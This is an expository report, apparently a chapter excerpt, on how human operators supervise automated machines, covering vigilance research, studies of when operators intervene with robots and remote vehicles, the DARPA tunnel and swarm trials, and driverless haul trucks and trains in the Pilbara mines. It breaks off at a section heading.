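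Detection rates in Mackworth's experiments fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind. In later experiments this vigilance decrement was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) notes that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

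A falling detection rate can have several causes. The operator may have become worse at telling a fault from normal running, or may see just as well but want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates these by counting false alarms as well as detections. It measures the operator's sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real faults the operator reports, F is the share of normal events the operator wrongly reports, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an operator starts a watch with H at 90% and F at 5%, which gives a d′ of 2.9. An hour later H has dropped to 80%. If F has also dropped, to 2%, d′ is still 2.9 and the operator has only become more cautious. If F is still 5%, d′ has fallen to 2.5 and the operator really is seeing less. *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research for relying on the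 first figure alone, which hides this difference.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people miss signals because they become more cautious about reporting them or less able to detect them. Klein and Feltmate's review describes an early suggestion that caution explains most misses when events come slowly, and that lost sensitivity matters more when they come fast. Recent work has challenged the claim about fast events. One reason is that a person who looks away or daydreams reports neither faults nor false alarms, which is statistically hard to distinguish from a mixture of caution and poor sensitivity. The cause matters to a control centre because new instructions might make a cautious operator more willing to report faults but would do little for one who isn't looking.

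Researchers also disagree about whether the vigilance decrement exists outside the laboratory. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes both positions. Hancock blames the dull displays used in experiments, which bore people and leave them with no sense of control. Warm and colleagues reply that automation has the same effect however good the display is, because it makes people monitor a machine they used to control. A drone experiment by Warm's group found a decrement.

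Experiments with more complex displays have had mixed results. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who watched three displays at once got worse at detecting signals from the first one onward. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

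Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied conditions closer to those of a real control room than Mackworth's, whose volunteers had one dull task and nothing to distract them. The fullest account of the experiment is a master's thesis from the same MIT laboratory, Hart's *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010). Thirty-nine people took part, three to a room, and software failures spoiled the data from nine of them. For four hours, each person supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched an area for targets and tracked those they found. The operator identified each target and approved any shot at a hostile one.

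Hart made the work extremely slow. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. The planning software prompted operators every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Operators had snacks, magazines and an internet connection, and could use their phones and talk to each other.

The mission required participants to act less than 2% of the time. In every group, they were active about 11% of the time because they invented extra work, such as additional searches. Even so, on average they spent 44% of the session distracted, with their eyes off the display. They gave it their full attention for 34% of the time and watched while doing something else for the remaining 22%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

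The effect on performance was smaller than these figures suggest. People who paid more attention tended to find and destroy targets faster, but the correlation was modest and narrowly missed statistical significance. More active operators also found and shot targets faster, but their vehicles spent less time tracking them, a job the software did largely by itself. Each additional percentage point of time an operator spent active went with a drop of about 0.6 of a percentage point in tracking time. Hart attributes this to operators interrupting the automation.

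The winner gave the display her full attention for 75% of the session. The man who came a close second was distracted for 37% of it. He spent about two hours arguing about politics with his back to the screen, but turned round to check his vehicles roughly 42 times an hour. Two others in the top eight were distracted about 70% of the time. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently.

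MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. Hart's figures do not support this, since the most attentive person won and attention generally went with better scores. They show that distraction did limited harm in a task where operators lost points for lateness and nobody could get hurt. Forty-two checks an hour is one every 86 seconds, and a haul truck at 54 km/h travels about 1.3 kilometres in that time.

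The same laboratory then tried to induce the runner-up's habit in other people. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students each complete two four-hour sessions. In one session, the students heard doorbell-like chimes in their headphones that became more and less frequent in a regular cycle. The chimes did not improve scores overall, and some participants found it confusing to hear them when they were already paying attention. The most distracted student did better than average with the chimes and worse than average without them, but one person's result is very weak evidence.

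These students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment with nearly the same task, and this accidental result may be the more important one. The researchers point out that most of the students scored low on a test of boredom proneness. The students also earned more per session. Any single figure for how much of a shift operators spend distracted therefore depends heavily on who the operators are and why they are doing the work.

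### Twenty-seven people and four tunnels

An operator who is watching a robot still has to decide when to intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this decision with 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experts. Each person watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems by itself, and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint.

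Each run included a planned failure, such as a dead end or a slope the robot could not climb, and the reference point was the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediates and experts, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot halting near a wall. Intermediates and experts waited until closer to the reference point because they knew that a stuck robot often frees itself. One intermediate gave it 10 to 20 seconds against a wall before acting.

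Most people placed the waypoint close to the robot, whatever their experience. The experts' waypoints varied little and turned the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed the robot in a poor direction, which caused detours. In one tunnel system, they sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

The robot explored significantly more ground after an intermediate or an expert had stepped in than it did alone. Interventions by novices made no significant difference, and some made matters worse. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while intermediates rated theirs at only 4.2. Eight people's ratings were missing.

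In the third tunnel system the robot did better without human help. It had no serious difficulty until late in the run, when it turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of taking a shorter new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. The rules of the experiment contributed to the result, since each person could intervene only once, and those who had done so earlier never saw the real mistake. A working operator could intervene again, but would still have spent time on a robot that didn't need help.

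The comparison between groups is less certain than its p-values imply. Jiang and colleagues tested only five experts and defined expertise largely by experience with this simulator, so the result may reflect familiarity with one robot rather than general skill. The statistical test also appears to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four. Nobody had to watch for long or divide their attention between robots. The finding that novices act too early is plausible, but it needs repeating with more people.

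### An alert that held people back

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 participants at Coventry University monitor fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated automated cars for 15 minutes each. Every car appeared as a video. The participants had to spot stuck cars and hand them to an imaginary colleague, while ignoring cars that had stopped for ordinary reasons such as a red light.

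Each video had a coloured border, a short message explaining why the car had stopped, and a timer showing how long it had been stationary. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds. In each session, the researchers turned this colour change off for one car's last stop. They expected that without the alert people would overlook cars that needed help.

Instead, people were significantly more likely to intervene without the alert, whether or not the car was in difficulty. The alert had prevented needless interventions, but also some that the researchers considered justified.

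Bogg and Birrell explain this by a preference for action over waiting and by the tension that an unresolved situation, such as a stationary car, creates. The data on ordinary stops fit this account, because people were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of all needless interventions happened when a car was picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants complained that they could not see whether anybody was getting in or out.

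The meaning of the colours suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers had told participants that amber meant the car had stopped but probably only for a while, so it reassured them as much as it warned them. Green meant that the car was moving. If the border stayed green around a car that had been standing for half a minute, a participant might reasonably conclude that its computer had failed. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an expected signal does not appear, which is not quite the same as showing that people without alerts intervene too much. Each participant also saw only two such stops of each kind.

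The text message had a stronger effect than the colour. Participants helped 92% of the time when the message asked for help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. This is encouraging for systems in which the car can detect that it is in trouble. It is a concern when a truck's sensors miss a boulder, because the truck would send no request and most people seem to take silence as a sign that all is well.

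### Why a needless intervention is an error

A missed intervention can end in a collision, but if operators step in whenever they have doubts, most of their interventions may be unnecessary when the machines rarely need help. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 stops, of which 10 need an operator. The operator helps in 9 of these and steps in needlessly in 6% of the other 990, so about 59 of the 68 interventions are unnecessary. At two minutes each, those 59 take up nearly two hours, during which another machine may be waiting for help it needs. They also lower the fan-out.

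Some needless interventions do direct harm. Hart's operators disturbed tracking that worked better without them, and novices in the tunnel study sent the robot on detours. On a road, taking over a vehicle that was managing on its own replaces a fast onboard controller with a person who sees everything after a delay. Frequent interventions could also prevent developers from learning which situations the machine could have resolved alone.

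The right balance depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that the machine needs help, stepping in is worthwhile when

p > N / (N + M)

where N is the cost of a needless intervention and M the cost of a missed one. If a miss is 99 times as costly, the operator should act on a 1% suspicion. If it costs only as much as a needless intervention, the operator should wait until trouble is more likely than not. A robot stuck in an empty tunnel loses only time while the operator waits, so the experts' patience made sense there. A moving truck with something grey in its path is a different matter, and an operator who had learned patience from robots that usually free themselves might wait too long.

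The formula assumes that the operator must either act now or never act. Often the operator has an easier third option, which is to look more closely. Participants in the Coventry experiment suggested an interior camera, which would have settled most of the doubts about passengers.

### Ten trucks and two desks

Many operators would have to watch, advise and drive in the same shift, but none of these experiments asked people to do all three. *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023) combined the tasks in a simulated control room developed with the Swedish truck maker Scania. Fifteen people, all recruited within the company, supervised ten automated trucks that shuttled between two freight hubs. They monitored and assisted the trucks from one desk, and moved to another with a steering wheel to drive them.

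Over about an hour and a half they dealt with five events. One truck requested permission to cross the side lines to get round a bathtub lying across the road. The sensors misread a puddle, so the operator had to drive through it. Another truck needed someone to steer it to a loading dock. One with a faulty sensor slowed to 30 km/h, and the operator had to order a safe stop. The fifth event, a stretch of roadworks, delayed the trucks but triggered no alarm and required no action.

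Participants treated switching between watching, assisting and driving as a natural part of the job, although the researchers had expected it to be hard. They were troubled instead by the limited view when driving, which was worse because they could see some camera images only at the other desk. One participant felt they had no option but to trust the system. Others asked who would be responsible if they hit something the screen had not shown.

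Several participants missed incoming alarms. Each alarm made a sound and appeared at the top of the screen, but the notice disappeared after a few seconds to avoid distracting people, leaving only less prominent entries in two lists. Participants wanted alarms ranked by urgency, and Andersson and colleagues conclude that operators should have to confirm each alarm so that fewer are missed. An alarm can also fail because of what it leads people to believe. The Coventry alert was more persistent, but it told people that the stop was probably harmless.

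Several participants thought they could easily monitor ten trucks as long as nothing else was happening, but they worried about handling two or more problems at once. The experiment did not test simultaneous problems, and its results include no rate of missed alarms. Many participants worked on developing automated or remotely operated trucks, so they knew more about such vehicles than new recruits would. Even so, some were bored after 90 minutes, during which they had been asked to talk aloud about what they were doing.

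### Where operators look

When several robots share a screen, some get more attention than others. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded where 12 people looked during eight minutes of video of two indoor robots, each filmed by three cameras. Afterwards, the participants replayed some of their glances and explained them. Software then drafted an "attention profile" for each participant, summarising what tends to draw their gaze, and the participants could correct it. The profiles are intended to let designers adapt a robot's behaviour or a display to the individual operator.

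To compare activities, the researchers divided the share of glances each one attracted by the share of time the robot spent on it. For example, grasping would score 2 if it took up 10% of the robot's time and drew 20% of the glances. Precise gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

This could be a problem for supervision, because a stuck robot often looks just like an idle one. If the pattern holds for field robots, operators may be least inclined to look at the robot that most needs help. The Coventry display countered this with a timer, which many participants said they valued.

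People who watched the same kind of scene agreed fairly well on which actions drew their gaze, but agreement across different scenes was much weaker. Zhou and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute these differences to lasting personal traits, because each participant saw a different combination of videos and all of them had to talk to the robots to stay engaged, which some did constantly and others only to give warnings. The explanations are also uncertain, as one participant could not tell whether the replay helped with remembering or produced false memories. The study did not measure whether people noticed faults, so an attention profile describes someone's habits but has not been shown to help make them a better operator.

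### One operator for thirty vehicles

In their review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) report that some commercial models have a single remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles. They dispute the assumption behind such plans, that a remote operator can easily replace the safety driver in the vehicle. They argue that remote operation is a different job, in which split attention and communication delay make it harder to understand a situation and intervene in time. They want the industry to ask under what conditions remote operation is appropriate, not only whether it is technically possible.

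The industry's best reply is that nobody would watch 30 videos. The vehicles would handle emergencies themselves, stop when they could not continue and then call for help. The operator would answer these calls, and the vigilance decrement would matter little because a call is hard to overlook. The Coventry participants' 92% response rate to requests for help and the ease with which the Scania participants changed tasks give this argument some support.

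If operators should be busy no more than 70% of the time, the limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite, each of 30 vehicles may take up only 2.3% of an operator's time. With two-minute calls, the reply therefore requires each vehicle to call no more than once every 86 minutes on average. Even then, if calls came at random, there would be about a 50% chance that when one vehicle called, at least one other also needed help. A pool of operators could handle much of this overlap, but not a storm or a network fault that stopped many vehicles together. If ten stopped at once and one person had to help them all, the last would wait 18 minutes.

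Such a wait may be acceptable in a depot and dangerous on a level crossing. The ratio of vehicles to operators therefore matters less than where the vehicles stop and whether they recognise their own failures. If they do recognise them, one operator for 30 vehicles looks feasible on quiet routes. If they sometimes drive on without noticing a fault, somebody has to be watching, and nothing in these experiments suggests that one person could watch 30 vehicles. The review's objection is much stronger against continuous monitoring than against answering calls from parked vehicles.

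### From volunteers to night shifts

The longest of these robot experiments lasted four hours, and in the shortest, people watched for eight minutes. Predator drone crews work shifts of up to 12 hours, according to MIT News. None of the experiments tested people at night or after poor sleep, although *Vigilance and Target Detection* warns that people are particularly unsuited to monitoring for rare events after disrupted sleep.

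Experiments also contain far too many events. In the Coventry study, each car might need help about once every ten minutes, so a person supervising nine cars saw nearly one such situation a minute. In a real centre, hours might pass between them. People detect signals less reliably when signals are rare, and people who practised with frequent signals later do better than those who practised with rare ones. A short, eventful test is therefore likely to make both the operator and the display look better than they would in a real centre.

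Other differences favour the professionals. They know their machines, and in the tunnel study familiarity went with better-timed interventions. They can take breaks and hand over to colleagues, and their mistakes have consequences, which may keep them more alert than volunteers who could win a gift card. But motivation did not prevent lapses in attention among the radar observers over the Bay of Biscay. Hart cites a study of Predator crews in which 92% of pilots reported moderate to total boredom and even four-hour shifts left people tired and bored.

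The general patterns in these results probably carry over to real centres: attention fades when little happens, people respond well to clear requests for help, and they are tempted to interfere when a robot stops for a long time without explanation. The percentages do not carry over, since even two groups of volunteers at the same university, doing nearly the same task, differed almost fourfold in the share of time they were distracted. To get its own figures, a control centre could stage rare, harmless faults during ordinary shifts, including the last hours of the night, and count how many its operators missed and how often they stepped in when nothing was wrong.

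## One operator and many robots: the DARPA tunnel and swarm trials

In the autumn of 2021, the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final trials of two research programmes in which one person directed many robots. In the Subterranean Challenge, a supervisor sent a handful of robots underground to search for hidden objects and had to judge what each robot had found. In OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a commander directed a swarm of more than 100 small drones and ground vehicles around a mock town, mostly by giving orders to groups.

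### Searching where radio does not reach

The Subterranean Challenge imitated a search for survivors after a disaster. Teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to look for objects such as backpacks, ropes, mobile phones and warm mannequins. The rules allowed each team only one human supervisor during a run, so a team could not add operators if the supervisor had too much to monitor.

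The supervisor worked at a base station, and robots lost contact with it as they went deeper, because rock blocks radio signals. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how robots from one of the leading teams, the Australian-led CSIRO Data61, dropped small radio relays along the way to extend the network further into the course. The supervisor had to order each drop, because choosing a good spot was too complicated to automate.

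Beyond the last relay, the robots explored by themselves. From time to time a robot drove back into range to upload its map and findings. Robots also exchanged data with each other, so one could carry another's findings back to base or explore a side passage that another had skipped. They divided the work by bidding for tasks, and each task went to the robot best placed and equipped for it.

The supervisor could drive a robot with a joystick, send it to a waypoint, or use what the team called directed autonomy, assigning a task or marking an area as important and letting the robots work out the rest. The team found directed autonomy the most effective. But no order could reach a robot outside the network. The supervisor might receive nothing from a robot underground for minutes and be unable to stop it, a much longer gap than the half-second video delay a remote driver may face.

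Objects counted towards the score only once the supervisor reported them. When a robot's software detected a possible object, it sent a picture and an estimated position. The supervisor checked them against each other and sent the object's type and location to a scoring server. A report earned one point if the type was right and the location was within five metres of the true one.

In the final prize run, each team could submit only 45 reports for 40 objects, so it had few to spare for mistakes. The detection software had to be sensitive enough to recognise objects in unfamiliar places, and it produced many false alarms. For the final, CSIRO Data61's robots used their onboard computers to track suspected objects and sent far fewer candidates to the base, because too many would have overwhelmed the supervisor.

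The final took place in a former mine in Louisville, Kentucky. CERBERUS, a team that relied mainly on four walking robots, and CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 points, while MARBLE came third with 18, according to NCCR Robotics. CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize because it reported its last object slightly earlier. Team Explorer came fourth with 17 points, although its robots explored more of the course than any other team's, according to Carnegie Mellon University, one of its members. To score, a team had to reach an object, recognise it, locate it accurately and report it in time, and even the winners missed 17 of the 40 objects.

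### Sixteen missions with and without steering

Every team in the contest had a supervisor, so the scores do not isolate the supervisors' contribution. Robinson and colleagues studied that contribution in 16 missions with CSIRO Data61's robots. The first four were hour-long cave searches in Queensland that the team had recorded earlier. The robots and their operator found 16 of 44 objects, including two that the operator identified by inspecting the map. The operator used the joystick for less than nine minutes in four hours. Because the robots had needed so little help, the researchers designed an experiment to test whether they could work without an operator's help.

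For the other 12 missions, they built three courses at a test site in Brisbane, with rocks, ramps, dead ends and narrow gaps. Each mission lasted 30 minutes and had 16 objects to find. Two operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, worked with three or four robots, some tracked and some legged. In six missions, the operators could intervene whenever they liked. In the other six, the robots decided where to go, and the operators only reviewed and reported what the robots found.

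| Measure | Operator could direct the robots | Robots directed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |

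Although Robinson and colleagues call the second condition full autonomy, a person still confirmed every find, because the software raised too many false alarms for its detections to be reported unchecked. In these runs the operators were not allowed to correct a wrong type or location, even if the picture showed the mistake. The nine extra objects therefore show the value of steering the robots and correcting their reports, but not what would have happened without a person.

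Steering helped most where the robots got stuck. In one pair of missions, the robots could not get through a narrow gap to new ground when they worked alone, but the operator got them through. In another mission, the robots got stuck at a tight spot near a chair. The operator thought a short push past it would have been enough for the software to start generating new tasks. Operators also noticed when the robots had left a whole branch of the course unexplored.

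On easier ground, the operator added little. In one pair of missions on the third course, the robots found all 16 objects by themselves about four minutes sooner than they had under the operator's direction. When operators could intervene, the robots spent 70% of the time in directed autonomy, and joystick driving took only about two minutes per mission.

The operator became the bottleneck in reviewing finds. The two average delays between detection and scoring totalled nearly three and a half minutes when operators also directed the robots, and about a minute and 40 seconds when they did not. One operator said that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". In a real search, an operator might not see a picture of an injured person until after guiding another robot through a door.

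The order of the missions probably exaggerated this difference. Each operator first directed the robots and then watched them search the same course autonomously, so on the second run the operator already knew where many of the objects were. This would have made reviewing easier and may also have raised the autonomous runs' scores. The researchers also had not asked the operators to report finds as fast as possible.

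Other features of the experiment made the operators' job easier than it would be in a disaster. The researchers placed the radio relays in advance, so the operators did not have to plan a network. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed every robot, and one operator admitted leaving safety concerns to the observers. The difference in emergency stops, two against three, is too small to show that human direction made the robots safer. With only two operators and six pairs of missions, the difference in objects found is also uncertain, and a single narrow gap could account for part of it.

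After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they would intervene less in future. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who distrusted the software had taken over and rolled and damaged the robots. Another reported intervening more because of a bad mood. Experienced operators, like the novices in the simulated tunnel study, can step in too soon.

### How tactics replaced orders to single robots

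OFFSET tested much larger groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on two commanders from one OFFSET team, who took turns in charge at Fort Campbell, an army base with a mock town for training. Their mission was to gather intelligence, then find and secure an important target. Coded tags around the town represented people, bombs and clues, and some could disable a robot by Bluetooth.

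The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the robots' positions on a three-dimensional model of the town, but could not see the robots directly. To search the outside of a building, the commander could point to it and choose a tactic called "Surveil". A central program, the dispatcher, then selected nearby drones with suitable cameras and translated the tactic into instructions for each. The drones planned their own routes around obstacles, and when one ran low on battery, another could take its place. With other tactics, the commander could have robots surround an area, follow another robot or explore inside a building.

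The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* reports that Adams compares this to choosing a "play" and making minor adjustments to it. The team also did much of the work beforehand, writing a mission plan made up of many tactics and dividing it into phases. The commander triggered each phase when conditions seemed right, and a single signal could launch searches of several buildings.

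The commander's workload therefore depended more on the number of tactics than on the number of robots. The fan-out formula does not fit this arrangement because it is based on an operator attending to one machine at a time. The commander could still choose particular robots for a tactic, which gave more control but took longer, or order a single robot to stop or return.

The team had designed its system for up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that went to the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150.

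### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload mainly from wearable sensors. Every five seconds, software analysed a 30-second window of measurements such as heart-rate variability, posture and background noise to estimate how hard the commander was thinking, listening and moving. It separately estimated the effort of speaking, and took the visual load from a prepared model of similar work. It combined the five components with equal weight. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and one below 25 as underload.

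Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable five-second estimates showed overload, or about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. Adams told Oregon State University that overload was frequent but lasted only a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders completed their missions. The low percentage is reassuring about fatigue but less so about emergencies, which may also last only a few minutes and are likely to come when the commander is busiest.

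The estimates are less exact than they look. The researchers had trained the software on a laboratory task in which people supervised a simulated aircraft, and they could not model the field missions in advance to check its results. The estimates are especially weak on visual load, which the software did not measure even though the commander depended on a headset display. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a later evaluation of drone pilots at the delivery company Wing, included an eye tracker. Equal weighting also lets a light load on speech or movement offset a very heavy load on vision or thought.

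Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. Their evidence supports this for expert commanders who direct a swarm through tactics. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week, so the study does not show how an ordinary soldier would cope. The swarm also needed people besides the commander to change the drones' batteries during missions and to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device, reviving drones that the tags had put out of action.

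### Noticing one robot's mistake

Giving an order to a group takes about the same effort whether it has ten robots or a hundred, but the number of mistakes grows with the number of robots. If each robot makes one mistake every five hours that it cannot correct by itself, ten robots need help twice an hour and a hundred need it 20 times. If the commander learns of every mistake immediately and each correction takes two minutes, commanding a hundred robots means spending 40 minutes of every hour on corrections.

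According to Mobility Engineering's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, people tend to perceive more than three or four objects as a group. They can quickly judge the group's average motion or central position, but they may lose track of individual objects as the spacing changes. In a large group, the average can easily hide one robot's failure. If one of four robots moving at 2 metres per second stops, their average speed falls to 1.5 metres per second, but if one of a hundred stops, it falls only to 1.98.

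Software can alert operators to some failures. The OFFSET interface announced failed tactics aloud, sounded a cue when a robot was put out of action, and displayed battery levels and lost connections. But it could alert the operator only to problems the system had detected. A robot that has misread its position and searched the wrong building may report success. Even with three or four robots to manage, one of the operators in Brisbane did not know a motor had failed until he checked that robot and saw that it had not moved.

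### Deciding which picture to believe

When an operator suspects a mistake, different robots may provide conflicting evidence. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied this with one ground vehicle and one drone. Thirty-three participants watched simulator videos in which the drone flew about ten seconds ahead of the ground vehicle. When the ground vehicle stopped and requested help, participants could let it continue or take control themselves.

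In the cases the researchers compared, the ground vehicle's camera always showed a clear road. The drone's earlier picture sometimes matched and sometimes showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Participants took over in 7.6% of cases when the pictures matched and in 31.8% when they conflicted. The road was clear in both conditions, so all of these takeovers were unnecessary. Participants could not be sure of that, because an old picture of an obstacle that has since moved looks much like a correct picture of one that the ground vehicle has missed.

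Participants did not take significantly longer to decide when the pictures conflicted. However, in most of the videos a replay of the drone's picture mistakenly appeared several seconds before the request for help, which gave them extra time to think. Nobody had to drive after choosing to take over, so the cautious choice took no extra work. Several participants were confused about how old the drone's picture was, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle. Even so, 30 of the 33 wanted to keep the drone's view, mainly because it helped them plan ahead. Andersson and Othman recommend displaying the time difference between the two views.

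This problem grows with the number of robots. At Fort Campbell, the robots repeatedly lost contact because they needed a direct line of sight to the radio base station. The commander's model of the town could therefore show current positions for some robots and older ones for others. The interface marked which robots were sending up-to-date information, but the commander still had to work out what the others might have done since losing contact.

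### What one correction can cost

Correcting a single robot can take all of a person's attention. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), by Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, describes a five-day exercise with KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency organisation. KHG's robots have no autonomy, and each had its own operator. A second robot followed the main one to give the main robot's operator an outside view, so one job occupied two robots and two people.

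In the main mission, the operator drove a tracked robot with an arm to a closed door, hooked the handle with a wire loop, and reversed while moving the arm to pull the door open. Inside, the operator had to find an object the size of a small battery, place it in a shielded container and drive out. Three trainees took about 65 minutes on average. Two needed instructions from a safety spotter beside the robot to get it out.

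Chiou and colleagues concluded that the demands on the operator's attention limited performance more than anything else. The operator had to interpret narrow, unsteady camera pictures while controlling a complicated arm, and stress led to many unnecessary movements. The evidence is largely the researchers' own experience as trainees, and regular KHG staff would probably do better. Few corrections in a swarm would be as difficult as opening a door with a wire loop. But if one took an hour, the commander would have to neglect the other 99 robots or hand the task to somebody else.

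The team also loses the robot's work while someone attends to it. In *Should we get involved?*, Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) simulated teams of 4 to 10 robots in a nuclear facility. They set each task's chance of failure to the robot's accumulated radiation dose plus the task's difficulty, divided by 200. They assumed that an operator who took over a robot to help with its task ("collaboration") would cut the difficulty to a third. For a robot with a dose of 20 and a task of difficulty 60, this lowers the chance of failure from 40% to 20%. In "intervention", the operator moved the robot to a different job, so its original task failed automatically.

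Collaboration reduced the number of failed tasks per run by about three, and intervention increased it by about nine. Both effects follow largely from the assumptions. Bolarinwa and colleagues' advice to avoid human intervention therefore applies only to diverting robots from their work, not to rescuing a robot in trouble.

In their simulation, intervention reduced the number of completed requests less when the team was larger. With four centrally managed robots, it cut the average from 5.85 to 3.85 out of a possible seven. With ten, it cut the average only from 6.45 to 6.20, because other robots could take over the abandoned tasks. However, the simulation included no limit on the operator's attention, which a larger team would strain further.

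### Which mistakes a swarm can absorb

Spare robots make some mistakes harmless. If one of 100 drones fails to search a roof, the dispatcher can send another, and the commander may never need to know why the first one failed. For this kind of work, a commander can reasonably watch the group's progress and ignore individual robots.

Extra robots cannot undo the harm if one drives into a bystander or attacks the wrong person. OFFSET provides little evidence about preventing such mistakes, because its robots could easily tell enemies from civilians by reading coded tags. The robots in the Subterranean Challenge had to recognise real objects, and a person had to check every detection. A swarm that had to tell real combatants from civilians would face the same difficulty. If a person had to approve each identification, the commander of 100 robots could fall behind much sooner than operators who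 struggled to keep up with three or four.

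## Driverless trucks and trains in the Pilbara mines

The Pilbara, in the north-west of Western Australia, is one of the world's main iron-ore regions. Driverless haul trucks carry ore and waste rock out of its pits, and Rio Tinto also sends ore to the coast on driverless trains. Operators control the trucks from rooms at the mines and in Perth, according to the state's Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS), quoted in Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. BHP's Perth centre is about 1,500 kilometres from the region, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019).

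*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) cites company reports of more than 350 driverless trucks in the region in 2019. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, drawing on the companies' figures, reports that the Roy Hill mine alone had converted 78 trucks of different makes by November 2026, and that these had driven 12.1 million kilometres without drivers. The trucks took more than three years to move their first 100 million tonnes and five months to move the latest 100 million.

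Rio Tinto runs up to 53 driverless trains of 240 wagons each, sometimes only 18 minutes apart, according to the Greek news report *Το αυστραλιανό τρένο που ξεπερνά τα 2 χιλιόμετρα και διασχίζει χωρίς οδηγό* (Gazzetta, May 2026). BHP's ore trains still had drivers in March 2024, when one hit the back of another at low speed in the port yard (ATSB, *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision*, 2024).

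### Permission to move

A driverless truck follows a virtual model of the mine's roads, intersections, loading points and dumps. The control system gives the truck an assignment and exclusive permission to use particular stretches of road. Laser scanners and radar on the truck detect obstacles, but Pascoe and colleagues found that the trucks could not distinguish tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle.

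Crewed vehicles carry equipment that reports their position and shows their drivers which stretches of road the driverless trucks have reserved. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort. Workers who want to enter an area must first lock it electronically. Pascoe and colleagues describe cases in which somebody forgot to lock an area or did not engage the button properly, and trucks drove into areas that were supposed to be closed.

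Control room staff mainly handle exceptions. They reassign a truck when its assignment no longer makes sense, clear it to pass an obstacle, tip a load that it has failed to tip, and impose speed limits on wet roads. Some of these orders override the truck's own protection. In one kind of incident, a truck stopped after detecting the bank of earth at the edge of a dump. When somebody overrode the detection, the truck reversed over the bank towards its assigned tipping point. The virtual model did not include the bank because nobody had surveyed it, so a technician checking the system could easily conclude that nothing was in the way.

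If a truck loses its link, it stops at once, and the mine sends people to recover it. Under the state's 2015 code of practice, which the regulator still listed in February 2025, autonomous mines should be at least as safe as crewed ones, even when machines lose contact with the control system. The Department of Mines and Petroleum also wants mines to have procedures for isolating an autonomous area and shutting down its machines. The code is guidance, although a court may treat it as evidence of what a mine could reasonably have done. It does not cover trains, so it provides little guidance for controllers monitoring a railway from Perth.

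### An intersection that only the computer knew

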